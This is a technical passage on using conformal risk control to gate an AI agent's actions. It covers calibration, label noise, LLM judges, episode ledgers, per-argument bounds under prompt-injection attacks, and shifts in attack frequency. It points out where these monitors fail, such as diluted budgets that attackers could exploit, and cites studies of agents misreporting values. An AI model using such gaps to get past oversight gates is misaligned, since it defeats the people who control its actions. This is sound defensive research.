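CRC depends only on the order of the scores, so the scores need not be calibrated probabilities. Scores are calibrated probabilities if 20% of the actions that score 0.2 turn out to be harmful, and likewise for every other value. This is separate from calibrating a threshold. If a developer squares every score, CRC selects the square of the original threshold and the gate executes the same actions. A critic whose scores all lie between 0.90 and 0.99 can be an excellent estimator if the harmful actions are at the top of that range.

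Conversely, a calibrated score can be useless. When 4% of actions are harmful, an estimator that gives every action a score of 0.04 is perfectly calibrated. But the scores don't distinguish harmful actions from safe ones, so a gate with a risk limit of 1% has to block every action.

The two properties are linked because, for a given budget, the gate that executes the most actions ranks them by their true probability of harm given what the estimator can observe. It therefore makes sense to train the estimator to predict that probability, even though the gate uses only the order of the scores. The exact values are often wrong. Feng and colleagues, for instance, trained their estimator on a mix in which about half the steps were harmful. If 4% of actions are harmful in use, an estimator trained on such a mix would give an action with a 4% chance of harm a score of about 0.5, though the order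 of the scores could still be correct.

Risk-neutral users, who care only about the average outcome, could do without conformal methods if they had calibrated probabilities. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, recall the standard result that if such users act as if the calibrated forecast were correct, no other rule based on the same forecasts has a higher expected value. If a wrong transfer costs €500 on average and an interruption costs €1, the gate should hold back any transfer with a probability of harm above 0.2%, and it needs no risk budget.

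Probabilities this small are hard to check. At 0.2%, the expected number of harms in 1,000 cases is only two, so a developer needs thousands of labelled cases near the cut-off to test the estimates. If the estimate were 0.1% when the true probability was 0.5%, the agent would act at an expected loss of €2.50 to avoid a €1 interruption.

Kiyani and colleagues prove that prediction sets carry all the information needed by risk-averse users, who want to limit how often the outcome falls below a promised level. The best rule given such a set is to choose the action whose worst outcome within the set is least bad. A gate following this rule executes if its set contains only "harmless" and abstains if the set contains "harmful", because the worst result of executing would then be the harm itself. The outcome falls below the promised level only when the gate executes an action that turns out to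 be harmful, so in this simple case the user's limit is a limit on the executed-harm rate, which CRC bounds.

With exactly calibrated probabilities, a developer could also meet this limit by adding up the probabilities of the actions that the gate would execute. But any error in the probabilities would then carry over to the harm rate. If they understate risk by a factor of three, executed harm is three times the budget. CRC avoids this by counting labelled harms instead of relying on the probabilities to be accurate.

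### When harmful and harmless actions look the same

A threshold cannot separate two actions with the same score. For example, an agent might propose to send a short text to an outside address. The text comes from a private file in some episodes and a public page in others, but the estimator receives only the message and gives the same scores in both cases.

Yu and colleagues calculate how often the gate must then keep a harmless send from executing. Let p be the share of such episodes in which the send is harmful, and assume that no other action in them can cause harm. Let q be the probability that the gate executes the send. Because the scores match at every step up to the send, q is the same for the harmful and harmless versions. The executed-harm rate is p × q, which stays within the budget α only if q is at most α/p. The gate must therefore keep the harmless send from executing with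 probability at least 1 − α/p.

With p = 4% and α = 1%, the gate has to stop at least 75% of the harmless sends, the same share as with the random estimator. The scores have to match over the whole history, not only at the end, because if they differ earlier, the gate may already have stopped one of the two episodes.

The proposition describes a stream made up entirely of such look-alike pairs. The limit is looser in a mixed stream. Suppose half of all cases are look-alike sends, 4% of those sends are harmful, and the gate executes no other harmful actions. Executing every look-alike send would then cause harm in 2% of all cases. With a harm budget of 1%, the gate may execute half of these sends and must stop half of the harmless ones.

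Using a larger model with the same inputs cannot overcome this limit, but adding a record of where the data came from can. In one test on constructed data leaks, Yu and colleagues removed two cues from the estimator's input: the recorded origin of the data and the exact text of the outgoing message. Either cue alone was enough to identify the leaks. With both removed, harm returned to the level of an agent with no gate, because they had kept the old thresholds. Recalibrating on such inputs would restore the bound, but it would also stop harmless sends.

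### Labels replace trust in the estimator

CRC bounds labelled harm, so a developer who no longer has to trust the estimator has to trust the labels. Let h be the label that the usual procedure would give the new action, and h* whether the action is truly harmful. The gate executes truly harmful actions of two kinds, those with h = 1 and those with h = 0. Hence

P(executed, h* = 1) = P(executed, h* = 1, h = 1) + P(executed, h* = 1, h = 0)

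≤ P(executed, h = 1) + P(executed, h* = 1, h = 0)

≤ α + P(executed, h* = 1, h = 0).

The true executed-harm rate is at most α plus the probability that the gate executes a harm that the labeller would have missed. The theorem does not bound that probability.

The gap between the true and labelled rates of executed harm depends on whether the estimator tends to miss the same harms as the labeller. Suppose 4% of actions are harmful and the labeller misses a quarter of them, without false alarms. Labelled harms then make up 3% of actions, and a gate that uses its full 1% budget executes a third of them. If missed harms score like the others, the gate also executes a third of those, which adds 0.33 percentage points to the true rate. If the estimator learned from the same labeller and gives low scores to the harms it missed, the gate may execute all of them. The true rate is then 2%, while every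 test against the same labels shows 1%.

One practical concern is that the estimator and the harm record may miss the same harms. Yu and colleagues search for an exact marker string both to record a privacy leak and to link an outgoing action to its source, so a paraphrased leak may escape both the record and the estimator. They acknowledge that nobody has independently audited the harm record for errors.

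The bound still holds when some harmless actions are labelled harmful, but these false alarms use up part of the budget. If a labeller finds every harm but also marks 5% of harmless actions as harmful, 8.8% of all actions carry a harm label. The gate must then hold back at least 89% of the actions labelled harmful, compared with 75% under perfect labels.

Research on label noise in conformal prediction is more reassuring, but it mostly concerns a different error. *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (2022) argues that noisy calibration labels typically make prediction sets too cautious, and that they are safe to use except in some adversarial cases. The model usually scores a wrong class label as implausible, which raises the cut-off and enlarges the sets. But in a gate, a harmful action labeled "harmless" is not counted as a harm, which loosens the threshold. *Adaptive conformal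 classification with noisy labels* (2023) shows that even in classification, label noise can raise or lower coverage, depending on the distribution of the scores.

The estimator must score an action before it runs, but the theorem allows a label to depend on what happened afterwards, such as whether the money left the account. Feng and colleagues restrict their labels to evidence available at the time of the step, to keep future information out of training. That restriction is unnecessary for calibration and may cause the labeller to miss harms that only became visible later.

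### Language models as labellers

Human review of thousands of agent actions is expensive, so researchers often let a language model assign the labels. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested six such judges on agents that work with electronic health records. Ghafouri created 416 faulty runs by inserting known errors into correct ones, then compared the judges' verdicts on each faulty run with those on its correct counterpart. With full information, the judges reached a discrimination score of 0.75. Access to the record system's actual responses improved the score by 0.39. Access to the agent's own reasoning did not improve the score overall, and it lowered the detection of misreported clinical values by 0.18. Those values were the hardest errors to detect, and a judge that relies on the agent's account of its work is likely to miss them.

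Judges also have trouble with long runs. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared three models from 2025 with the majority verdict of three human annotators on 200 cases from coding agents. Agreement was strong on narrow checks, such as whether the agent had read the required files, but weaker on whether it had followed its instructions, because this required tracking all its actions through long logs. A harm that builds up over several steps poses the same problem.

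Human labels are imperfect too. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people separately marked the types of error in saved agent runs and agreed on 86.8% of the decisions. Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.47. Agreement between a language model and the humans was about the same, at 88.0% with a κ of 0.54. These labels concern reasoning errors, not harm, but they show that agreement rates can make a labeller seem more reliable than it is when most answers are "no". If 4% of actions are harmful, a judge that calls every action harmless is right 96% of the time but misses every harmful one.

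The direction of the errors matters more for a gate than their number. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a language model's labels differed from human labels on 13.6% of texts in a hate-speech collection, mostly because the model flagged texts that people had judged acceptable. A judge with that bias would make a gate too strict. Instructions can create the opposite bias. For two of the three harm types, Feng and colleagues instruct the judge to answer "not harmful" when the evidence is insufficient.

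A developer can estimate the missing term by auditing 1,000 random actions from a separate log. Careful reviewers examine those that the gate would execute and the judge labelled harmless. If they find no harm, the rate of executed but unlabelled harm is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. A user who accepts a total risk of 1% could then run CRC at 0.7%. Reducing the allowance for missed harms to 0.1% requires auditing about 3,000 random actions and again finding no harm.

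### Calibration sets with an altered share of harm

Harmful actions are rare, so developers often overrepresent them in their data. This is acceptable in the training set, since the estimator only has to learn a good ranking, but it breaks exchangeability in the calibration set, because a new action is then less likely to be harmful than a random calibration case.

If calibration and use differ only in the share of harmful actions, and the calibration cases are otherwise typical of harmful and harmless actions, a gate that just meets its budget α in calibration has an executed-harm rate in use of α multiplied by the share of harmful actions in use and divided by their share in calibration. If half the calibration cases are harmful, a 1% budget lets the gate execute only 2% of harmful actions. If 4% of actions in use are harmful, the executed-harm rate is then 0.08%, well below the budget.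 But the gate holds back 98% of harmful actions when 75% would have been enough, which causes many more false alarms.

The opposite error, a calibration set with a smaller share of harmful actions than the agent proposes in use, is dangerous. If 0.8% of actions are harmful in a large calibration set but 4% are harmful in use, CRC with a 1% budget will execute every action, and the harm rate will be 4%.

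Test data can differ greatly from ordinary use. In *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, 85–94% of the cases involving arguments that set the target of an action, such as a recipient, came from attacks. A user whose agent is rarely attacked would see far less executed harm than the budget allows. But when attacks are rare, a gate can also meet its overall budget while allowing a large fraction of them.

If a developer discards some harmless cases from a calibration set, restoring the original case count corrects for this exactly. Suppose a developer logs and labels 10,000 typical actions, 400 of them harmful, and keeps all 400 but only 480 of the harmless ones. With n = 880 and a budget of 1%, calibration allows 7 executed harmful actions. The discarded cases have zero loss at every threshold, so the developer can set n back to 10,000, which allows 99. To apply the rule, the developer needs only the scores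 of the harmful cases and the original total. This doesn't work for harmful cases written specially for the calibration set, since they have no original total.

A developer can calibrate on harmful cases alone, as *Beyond Aggregate Risk* proposes for attacked arguments. CRC then bounds the share of harmful actions that the gate executes, and this bound does not change when harm becomes more or less common. A developer who knows that at most 4% of actions are harmful can set the share to 25%, which limits executed harmful actions to 1% of all actions. The calibration cases still have to resemble the harmful actions that occur in use, and the developer has to get the 4% figure from another source.

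## Which rate is bounded: per action, per episode or per argument

CRC bounds the average of whatever loss the developer defines. A 1% limit can therefore apply to all proposed actions, only the executed ones, whole episodes or individual arguments in a tool call. A gate that keeps one of these rates at 1% can leave another at 50%.

### All proposals or only the executed ones

The harm rate among executed actions equals the executed-harm rate divided by the execution rate. So if the gate executes a share c of proposals, the budget α limits the harm rate among executed actions to α/c. With α = 1%, that limit is 1.1% when the gate executes 90% of proposals and 5% when it executes 20%.

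Feng and colleagues define both rates in their appendix, but their claim about autonomous actions conflates them. The two rates were close on their mixed test set, at 2.19% and 2.44%, where the gate executed about 90% of steps.

The gap can be wide only if the agent often proposes harmful actions. If the gate is no more likely to allow a harmful action than a harmless one, the share of harmful actions among those executed cannot exceed their share among all proposals. In that case, 5% of executed actions can be harmful only if at least 5% of proposals are, for instance while someone is attacking the agent.

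Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, call the two quantities marginal and selective deployment risk. They recommend the marginal risk when total harm must stay under a fixed limit. With 10,000 proposals and α = 1%, the gate executes at most 100 harmful actions on average, however many actions it executes. An insurer of the agent's mistakes would want that limit. The selective risk suits a user who wants to know how far to trust an action the gate has let through.

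Selective risk is harder to bound because its denominator, the number of executed actions, changes with the threshold. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) points out that standard CRC avoids this difficulty by bounding the marginal risk. The nine invented cases from the calibration by hand illustrate the problem.

| Threshold τ | Actions executed | Harmful actions executed | Executed-harm rate | Harm rate among executed actions |
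|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 2 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.20 | 3 | 1 | 11% | 33% |
| 0.58 | 6 | 1 | 11% | 17% |
| 0.67 | 7 | 2 | 22% | 29% |
| 0.80 | 8 | 2 | 22% | 25% |
| 0.91 | 9 | 3 | 33% | 33% |

Only the last column both rises and falls as τ increases. With a 25% limit, τ = 0.80 passes even though the stricter thresholds 0.67 and 0.20 fail.

Angelopoulos converts the ratio u/c into an average, where u is the fraction of all actions that are executed and harmful and c is the fraction that are executed. An executed action has a loss of 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, and an action that the gate holds back has a loss of α. The average loss is u + α(1 − c), which is at most α if and only if u/c is at most α. As τ passes an action's score, the loss rises from α to 1 if the action is harmful and falls from α to 0 if it is harmless. The loss is therefore not monotone in τ, so the proof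 of the CRC bound does not cover it.

The repair from Angelopoulos and colleagues assigns each action the highest loss it would have at any stricter threshold. This is useless here because a harmless action then always has a loss of α. The average loss is therefore already α before the gate executes any harmful action, the correction for the new case pushes it over the limit, and the only remaining option is to stop every action.

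Angelopoulos instead analyses the most permissive threshold whose average cost on the calibration set is at most α. For budgets below one half, he shows that the harm rate among executed actions is at most

α + 2(1 − α) × E[K] / (n + 1).

K is the most places the threshold can move in the sorted list of scores when one case is removed. It is small if harm quickly becomes common above the threshold. Suppose one in ten of the actions scored near the threshold is harmful. Removing one harmful calibration case then lets the threshold rise by roughly eleven places, and with 999 cases and α = 1% the bound is about 3.2%. Reducing the excess over α to 0.1 percentage points would take about 22,000 cases. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* shows that without conditions on the scores the excess can be larger, of order √(log m / n) with m candidate thresholds.

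*Learn then Test* gives a firmer guarantee by running a hypothesis test on each threshold. To certify a 1% harm rate among executed actions with 90% confidence, a developer needs at least 230 executed calibration actions, even if none causes harm. If the gate executes 20% of proposals, that takes about 1,150 labelled cases. The tests have to start at a threshold loose enough to execute 230 actions, because stricter thresholds execute too few to pass even with no harms.

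Averaging only over the calibration actions that the gate would let through breaks exchangeability, because the gate's threshold depends on the calibration cases but not on the new one. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) proves that the selected cases remain exchangeable if the selection rule treats the new case like the others. A fixed filter such as "payments only" meets that condition.

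Bai and Jin control the selective risk for a batch of m pending actions. For each action they compute an e-value, a non-negative number E such that L × E has an expected value of at most 1, where L is the action's unknown loss. If the gate executes k actions only when each has an e-value of at least m/(αk), their average loss is at most α/m times the sum of L × E over the batch. The expected value of this bound is at most α. The guarantee requires only exchangeability and has no extra term.

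Agents propose one action at a time. In a batch of one, the average loss per executed action is the loss if the gate executes and zero otherwise, so the selective risk equals the marginal risk. The method therefore helps only when many proposals are waiting at once, such as a queue of refunds from separate customers.

If the budget is higher than the harm rate without a gate, the gate does not have to block any actions under either rate. Yu and colleagues tested an episode budget with one agent that caused recorded harm in 13.3% of episodes without a gate. When the budget was 20%, the gate let every action through.

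### From one action to a whole episode

A person who delegates a task usually cares whether the whole task ended without harm. Suppose each action in a fifty-action episode has a 1% chance of being both harmful and executed. If the actions are independent, the chance that at least one harmful action is executed is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5%. If they are dependent, that chance can be as low as 1%, when either every action in an episode causes harm or none does, and as high as 50%, when no episode contains more than one harm. *ToolChain-CRC* states the same limits for the combined risk of a run, which lies between its largest step risk and the sum of all its step risks.

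Dividing the per-episode limit by the number of actions in an episode restores control of the per-episode rate. For a 50-action episode, a limit of 1% becomes 0.02% per action, which CRC can guarantee only with at least 4,999 labelled actions.

Some losses are defined per episode but still don't show how risk grows. Yu and colleagues examine a harmful-step rate, which is 1 divided by the number of executed actions if the episode contains harm, and 0 otherwise. They prove that for any budget α and any share p greater than α, there is a distribution of episodes for which this rate stays at or below α at every threshold, even though executing every action causes harm in a share p of episodes.

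In the construction, every episode has K actions, with K at least 1/α, and any harm occurs at the last action. If K = 100 and 40% of episodes end in harm (p = 40%), a harmful episode has a step rate of 1%, and the average step rate across all episodes is 0.4%.

Yu and colleagues caution that their proposition does not show that CRC would accept the execute-everything threshold at every sample size. In this example, CRC would accept it with about 165 or more calibration episodes if 40% of them are harmful. The effect also appeared in their replay of logged runs, where a gate with a 5% limit on the step rate kept that rate at 2.7%, but 13.3% of episodes contained harm, the same share as without a gate.

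Their remedy is a loss that counts any harm done before the gate stops the episode, which it does at the first proposed action that scores above τ. A ledger records harms from the actions executed before that point, using harm types the developer fixes in advance. The loss is 1 if the ledger contains any harm and 0 if it is empty. An entry stays even if the agent later repairs the damage or the gate stops the episode one step later.

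Suppose an episode has five actions with scores of 0.10, 0.35, 0.20, 0.60 and 0.15, and the fourth action leaks private data. A threshold of 0.30 ends the episode before the second action, and a threshold of 0.50 ends it before the fourth. With a threshold of 0.60 or above, all five actions run and the loss is 1.

Raising τ can only lengthen the executed part of an episode, and a longer run can only add entries to the ledger. The loss is therefore monotone, and the CRC theorem applies with episodes as the cases. Actions within an episode may depend on one another in any way, as long as the episodes are exchangeable. A loss that credited later repairs would not be monotone, because a longer run could then lower it.

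For a 0/1 ledger, calibration needs only the highest score in each harmful episode up to and including the first harmful action, which is 0.60 here. The gate lets that action run exactly when τ is at least this score. The developer can then run the same scan as for single actions, using these highest scores in place of the action scores.

The episode bound requires many labels and can interrupt many harmless episodes. A 1% budget needs at least 99 labelled episodes. At fifty actions each, these contain 4,950 actions, nearly as many as the 4,999 needed for the divided budget. A single abstention ends the run, so the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of actions, as the chance of harm does. If the gate holds back 2% of harmless actions, independently of one another, it interrupts 64% of harmless fifty-action episodes.

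*ToolChain-CRC* also treats the whole run as one case, but its loss is zero whenever the gate intervenes. If an agent leaks a file at step 3 and the gate intervenes at step 8, the leak counts in the ledger of Yu and colleagues but not in the loss of *ToolChain-CRC*. This loss suits a research assistant whose harm is a wrong final answer, because withholding the answer prevents the harm, but not an agent that sends emails or money before the gate intervenes.

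The way *ToolChain-CRC* combines step scores also affects which runs it stops. Its default run score is 1 minus the product of (1 − step score) over all steps. Fifty steps that each score 0.05 give a run score of 0.92, higher than the 0.90 from a single step that scores 0.90. The bound still holds, but a long routine task may look riskier than a short run with one alarming action.

### When logged runs can replace live ones

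Calibrating an episode loss requires knowing its value at every candidate threshold. Running the agent again for each threshold would take a lot of compute, so Yu and colleagues replay logs of ungated runs. For each threshold, they follow each log until the gate would have rejected an action, then read the ledger at that point.

They prove that this gives the same result as a live run under certain conditions. Both runs must start in the same state and share the same random choices by the agent and the environment. The gate must see the same information in both, and before its first rejection it must not send the agent messages or change anything. The agent then makes the same first proposal in both runs, and the gate gives the same verdict. If the gate executes the action, the environment returns the same result, so the next proposal is also the same, and so on until the first rejection.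 Neither run executes the rejected action, so the two ledgers match.

The equivalence fails if the gate warns the agent, edits its prompt or asks it to retry, because the agent may then act differently from how it did in the log. Many practical designs do this, including *ToolChain-CRC* and the system of Feng and colleagues, which can tell the agent to reflect and continue. To get an episode bound for such a gate, a developer has to collect runs that include these interventions.

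Interventions may also break monotonicity, because a stricter threshold can cause a greater loss. Suppose a strict gate rejects a harmless payment from a current account, and the agent instead makes a harmful credit card payment through a form that the gate scores as harmless. A looser gate would have executed the first payment and avoided this loss. Stopping the agent for good at the first rejection also prevents it, but leaves a person to finish the task.

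Replay also reveals a weakness of per-action calibration on ungated logs, which include actions taken after a gate would have stopped the run. A live gate never evaluates such actions, so the calibration cases do not represent the proposals it will receive.

### One argument inside a tool call

To use a software tool, an agent fills in named arguments, such as the recipient, subject and body of an email. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* assigns each argument a role. A target determines where an action goes, a credential determines whose authority it uses, and content is text that may legitimately come from outside. An argument counts as violated if untrusted input has changed it against the user's intent. The harm to limit is a violated argument that the gate allows.

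Let p_r be the share of all arguments that have role r, and V(r) the share of role-r arguments that are both violated and allowed. The average over all arguments is the sum of p_r × V(r). Every term is at least zero, so an average of at most α implies only that

V(r) ≤ α / p_r.

Targets made up about 12% of arguments in the test data, so a 1% budget over all arguments permits violations in up to about 8% of targets if every violation falls in that role. In a sample of 1,000 arguments, the budget allows ten violations, and all ten may be among the 120 targets. Across the six language models tested, the share of targets ranged from 6% to 21%, so the maximum violation rate among targets ranged from about 17% down to about 5%.

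A gate that learns only the average loss cannot distinguish violations that affect content from those that affect targets. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* constructs two situations with identical scores and average losses, one where all violations affect content and one where they all affect targets. The gate behaves the same way in both, so to keep target violations at 1% it has to hold the average loss to 0.12%, even where nobody attacks a target.

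The dilution by 12% depends on averaging over arguments. A 0/1 label that marks the whole call as harmful when its recipient is wrong avoids it, since the harmless subject and body do not reduce the loss. Calls without a recipient still dilute the loss. If 30% of calls have one, a 1% budget permits a wrong recipient in up to 3.3% of those calls. The same arithmetic applies to any subgroup. If taps in banking apps are 2% of a phone agent's proposals, a 1% executed-harm budget permits executed harm in up to half of them.

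*Beyond Aggregate Risk* gives each role its own budget and runs CRC separately on the calibration arguments with that role. A developer can set a 1% budget for targets and leave ordinary content unrestricted. The gate compares each argument with the threshold for its role. If it rejects a value, it substitutes a trusted value when it has one and abstains otherwise. For example, the gate can restore the recipient that the user named in an email and leave the body unchanged.

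Separate budgets require enough data for each role. The calibration sets contained 145 to 531 targets, depending on the model, but never more than 22 credentials, which is too few for a 1% budget. The method therefore pools credentials with targets and commands. The bound then applies to the pool as a whole, so violations involving credentials are diluted again. If credentials are 3% of the pool, a 1% budget permits violations in up to a third of them.

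An attack that changes one recipient of a five-recipient email may change the others too, so counting all five as separate cases overstates the evidence. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* suggests keeping one random argument of each role per episode, or recording whether any argument of that role was violated and allowed in the episode, but its main results count every argument.

Keeping a role within its budget does not bound every rate a user might care about. V(r) is the share of all targets, including those the gate rejects, that are both violated and allowed. If the gate allows 20% of targets, a 1% budget permits violations in 5% of the allowed ones. A call with a target, a credential and a command, each held to 1%, can contain a violation up to 3% of the time. The bounds also do not cover an agent that calls the wrong tool with correct arguments.

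### Minor and severe harm

If the labeller marks both as harmful, a 0/1 loss gives the same weight to a mis-tap that opens the wrong photo and a transfer that drains an account. Feng and colleagues grade their 150 harmful test tasks as critical, high or medium risk, 50 of each, but their loss uses only the 0/1 label.

CRC can also handle graded harm. Give each harmful action a severity w between 0 and B, and let its loss be w if the gate executes it and 0 otherwise. This loss is still monotone, and with B in place of the added 1, the threshold must satisfy

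(w-weighted sum of executed calibration harms + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The theorem then bounds the expected severity per proposed action. Yu and colleagues' ledger also allows weights, as long as the total stays between 0 and 1 and never decreases during the run.

Weighting harms by severity can make a gate more dangerous if the developer keeps the same α. Suppose a drained account has weight 1 and a mis-tap has weight 0.01. With 999 calibration cases and α = 1%, the 0/1 rule allows nine executed harms of any kind. The weighted rule allows nine drained accounts, or eight drained accounts and a hundred mis-taps. The weighted rule is never stricter than the 0/1 rule, because it only lowers the weight of minor harms.

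The benefit comes from lowering the budget at the same time. With α = 0.1% and 9,999 cases, the weighted rule again allows a total severity of 9, which now means at most nine drained accounts or 900 mis-taps in 9,999 actions. A 0/1 loss with the same budget would allow only nine harms of any kind, so it would probably stop the agent constantly over minor errors.

If the expected severity is at most α, the probability of causing harm of severity w or more is at most α/w. The average does not distinguish a frequent small loss from a rare large one. An expected loss of €5 per action could mean losing €5 every time or a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing €5,000.

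Expressing losses in money makes the budget easier to interpret, but it also shows how much data is needed to bound severe harm. If the largest possible loss is €5,000, the correction with 999 cases is €5 per action, even if no harm was observed. A budget of €1 needs at least 4,999 cases. Capping the recorded loss at €500 would reduce that to 499, but the bound would then count a €5,000 loss as €500.

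The risk score should change along with the loss. An action with a 2% chance of losing €5,000 has an expected loss of €100, while one with a 50% chance of wasting €1 has an expected loss of 50 cents. A gate that scores actions by their predicted probability of harm would stop the second action first. Bai and Jin suggest the predicted loss as a natural score, which would reverse that order.

Developers who find it hard to assign a weight to a leaked photo can instead set a separate budget for each kind of harm. They run CRC once for each kind, counting only harms of that kind, and use the strictest of the resulting thresholds. Each bound still holds, because tightening a threshold cannot increase any of the losses. Budgets of 1% for mis-taps and 0.1% for irreversible payments then require at least 999 labelled actions, and the payment budget will often determine how much the agent may do alone.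 If payments can be recognised before execution, developers can give them a separate threshold and avoid applying the stricter one to every other tap.

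## What remains of the guarantee when the data change

Every bound so far requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable. A deployed agent can break this assumption in at least five ways, and what a developer can still prove depends on which one occurs.

| What changes | Why the calibration cases no longer match | What a developer can still prove |
|---|---|---|
| A new app or tool appears | No calibration case comes from it | The original bound, if the gate holds back every action in the new app |
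| The agent gets a new base model | It proposes different actions on the same screens | A slightly looser bound, if the developer knows the probability that each model gives each action |
| Steps depend on one another | Each tap determines the next screen | The original bound per episode, if whole episodes are exchangeable |
| The gate's refusals change what the agent does next | Ungated logs contain no reactions to refusals | A bound for one fixed gate, from fresh runs with that gate |
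| An attacker chooses the inputs | The attacker can react to the gate | A bound over attacks listed in advance, or on the long-run average |

If the gate holds back every action in a new app, those actions have zero loss, and the bound still covers the remaining actions as long as their distribution has not changed. The gate can recognise a new app by its name, but a redesigned payment screen in a familiar app is harder to detect.

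The replay argument of Yu and colleagues covers a gate only up to its first refusal. If the gate prompts the agent to try again, a developer can instead fix a threshold, run the gated agent on fresh tasks and count the harmful episodes. If 230 independent episodes end without harm, the harm rate per episode is below 1% with 90% confidence. Testing another threshold requires new runs, because the agent behaves differently under each one.

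### A bound from the size of the change

Let P be the distribution of the calibration cases and Q the distribution of the new case. The total variation distance, TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no cases in common.

At a fixed threshold τ, executed harm is an event: the case is harmful and scores at most τ. Its probability under Q therefore exceeds its probability under P by at most TV(P, Q). If the new case is independent of the calibration cases, this holds for whatever threshold they produce. Averaging over calibration sets gives

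expected loss under Q ≤ expected loss under P + TV(P, Q) ≤ α + TV(P, Q).

Suppose 97% of cases in use follow the old distribution and 3% come from a new tool. The distance between the old and new distributions is then at most 3%, so a gate with a 1% budget has an expected executed-harm rate of at most 4%. When the budget is small, even a small shift can add more to the bound than the budget itself.

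Only the risk score and the harm label enter the loss, so P and Q can be the distributions of that pair. If a redesign changes every screen, the distance between the old and new distributions of screens is 1, but the bound barely changes if the estimator still gives the same scores to the same kinds of action. Measuring the distance between P and Q requires labels from the new period. A log of scores alone can reveal a change but can't rule one out, because harm may have become more common at the same scores.

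Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a version of the bound that allows every calibration case to come from a different distribution. This version uses the sum of the distances between each calibration case and the new one. With 999 cases, each at a distance of 1%, the sum is 9.99, so the bound is useless for a loss that cannot exceed 1. The simpler bound gives 2% here, but it requires all the calibration cases to be independent draws from one distribution.

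### When attacks become more common

Suppose that 5% of calibration cases contain an attack, and that the agent proposes a harmful action in all of those cases and in no others. With a large calibration set and a 1% limit on executed harm, CRC picks a threshold at which the gate executes 20% of the harmful proposals. If attacks later rise to half of all cases, executed harm rises in proportion, to 10% of cases.

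The distance between these two mixtures is at most 45%, so the bound above allows an expected loss of up to 46%. A bound based on ratios is tighter here: if no kind of case is more than W times as common in use as in calibration, the expected loss is at most W × α. Attacked cases are ten times as common in use, so W is 10 and the bound is exactly the 10%.

Calibrating only on attacked cases removes this dependence on how common attacks are, like the earlier calibration only on harmful cases. If the budget is b per attacked case and a share q of all cases are attacked, the attacked cases add at most q × b to the executed-harm rate. The table compares the two gates at b = 2%.

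| Share of cases attacked in use | Calibrated on a mix with 5% attacked, α = 1% | Calibrated on attacked cases only, b = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 100% | 20% | 2% |

The second gate must hold back 98% of the harmful proposals instead of 80%. Because it cannot detect which cases contain an attack, it applies the stricter threshold to ordinary work as well, so users are interrupted more often even in months without attacks. If ordinary cases can also cause harm, the developer calibrates on them separately and uses the stricter of the two thresholds.

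An overall budget allows a high rate in one group. If one kind of attack makes up a tenth of the attacked calibration cases, a gate with a 2% budget may execute up to 20% of the attacks of that kind. Attackers who notice this can switch to using only that kind. A developer can calibrate on each known kind separately and use the strictest threshold. The bound then holds for every mixture of the known kinds, but not for a kind that nobody has recorded. Each known kind needs at least 49 labelled cases for a 2% budget.

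### Reweighting the calibration cases

If the developer knows how the mix has changed, weights can restore the original budget. The weight w of a case is its probability in use divided by its probability in calibration. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend CRC with such weights, which for a gate means choosing the most permissive τ that satisfies

(w₁L₁(τ) + … + wₙLₙ(τ) + w) / (w₁ + … + wₙ + w) ≤ α,

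where w without an index is the weight of the new case. The theorem requires that only the inputs change. The probability of harm for any given input has to stay the same.

If 500 of 10,000 calibration cases are attacked and the attacked share rises to 50% in use, each attacked case gets a weight of 0.50/0.05 = 10 and each ordinary case a weight of 0.50/0.95, or about 0.53. With a 1% budget, and if all the harms occur in attacked cases, the weighted rule allows 9 executed harms in the calibration set, whereas the unweighted rule allows 99. Nine harms are 1.8% of the 500 attacked cases, so the executed-harm rate in use is about 0.9%. The limit is 9 whether the new case is attacked or ordinary, so in this example the gate can apply it without determining which kind the case is.

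With 1,000 calibration cases, 50 of them attacked, the weighted rule allows no executed harm. Weighting makes full use of the attacked cases but does not increase their number.

The guarantee also depends on correct weights. If the attacked share turns out to be 80% instead of 50%, the gate with 9 allowed harms has an executed-harm rate of about 1.4%. An app that never appeared in calibration would need an infinite weight, so reweighting cannot cover it.

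Developers rarely know the weights, but they can estimate them by training a classifier to tell calibration inputs from recent ones. This requires no harm labels, and Angelopoulos and colleagues report good practical results. However, Prinster and colleagues point out that estimation error removes the exact guarantee, and that the weights are hard to estimate when the inputs have many dimensions, as phone screens and long texts do. Coarser weights, such as the per-app weights in *CORA*, are easier to estimate but don't account for changes within an app.

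### Adjusting the threshold after observed harm

A developer who cannot predict how the data will change can use online methods, which update as new data arrive. Prinster and colleagues contrast these methods with weighting. The first online method in this line was adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021 and Feldman and colleagues extended to other losses in 2023. In conformal decision theory, from Lekeufack and colleagues (2024), the update directly adjusts the agent's next decision.

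For an action gate, the simplest rule of this kind changes the threshold after every proposed action:

τₜ₊₁ = τₜ + η(α − Lₜ).

Lₜ is 1 if the gate executed a harmful action at step t and 0 otherwise, and η is the step size. With α = 1% and η = 0.05, each harmful action the gate executes lowers the threshold by 0.0495, and each proposal that doesn't lead to one raises it by 0.0005.

The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After T steps, the total change in the threshold equals η times (Tα minus the number of executed harms). Rearranged,

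average loss = α + (τ₁ − τₜₒₜ) / (ηT),

where τₜₒₜ is the threshold after the last update. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so once the threshold is below 0 the gate executes nothing and the threshold can only rise. It therefore never falls below −η, and the average loss is at most α + (τ₁ + η)/(ηT). Starting at 0.60, that is about 2.3% after 1,000 actions and 1.13% after 10,000. If the developer also caps the threshold at 1, the upper bound still holds.

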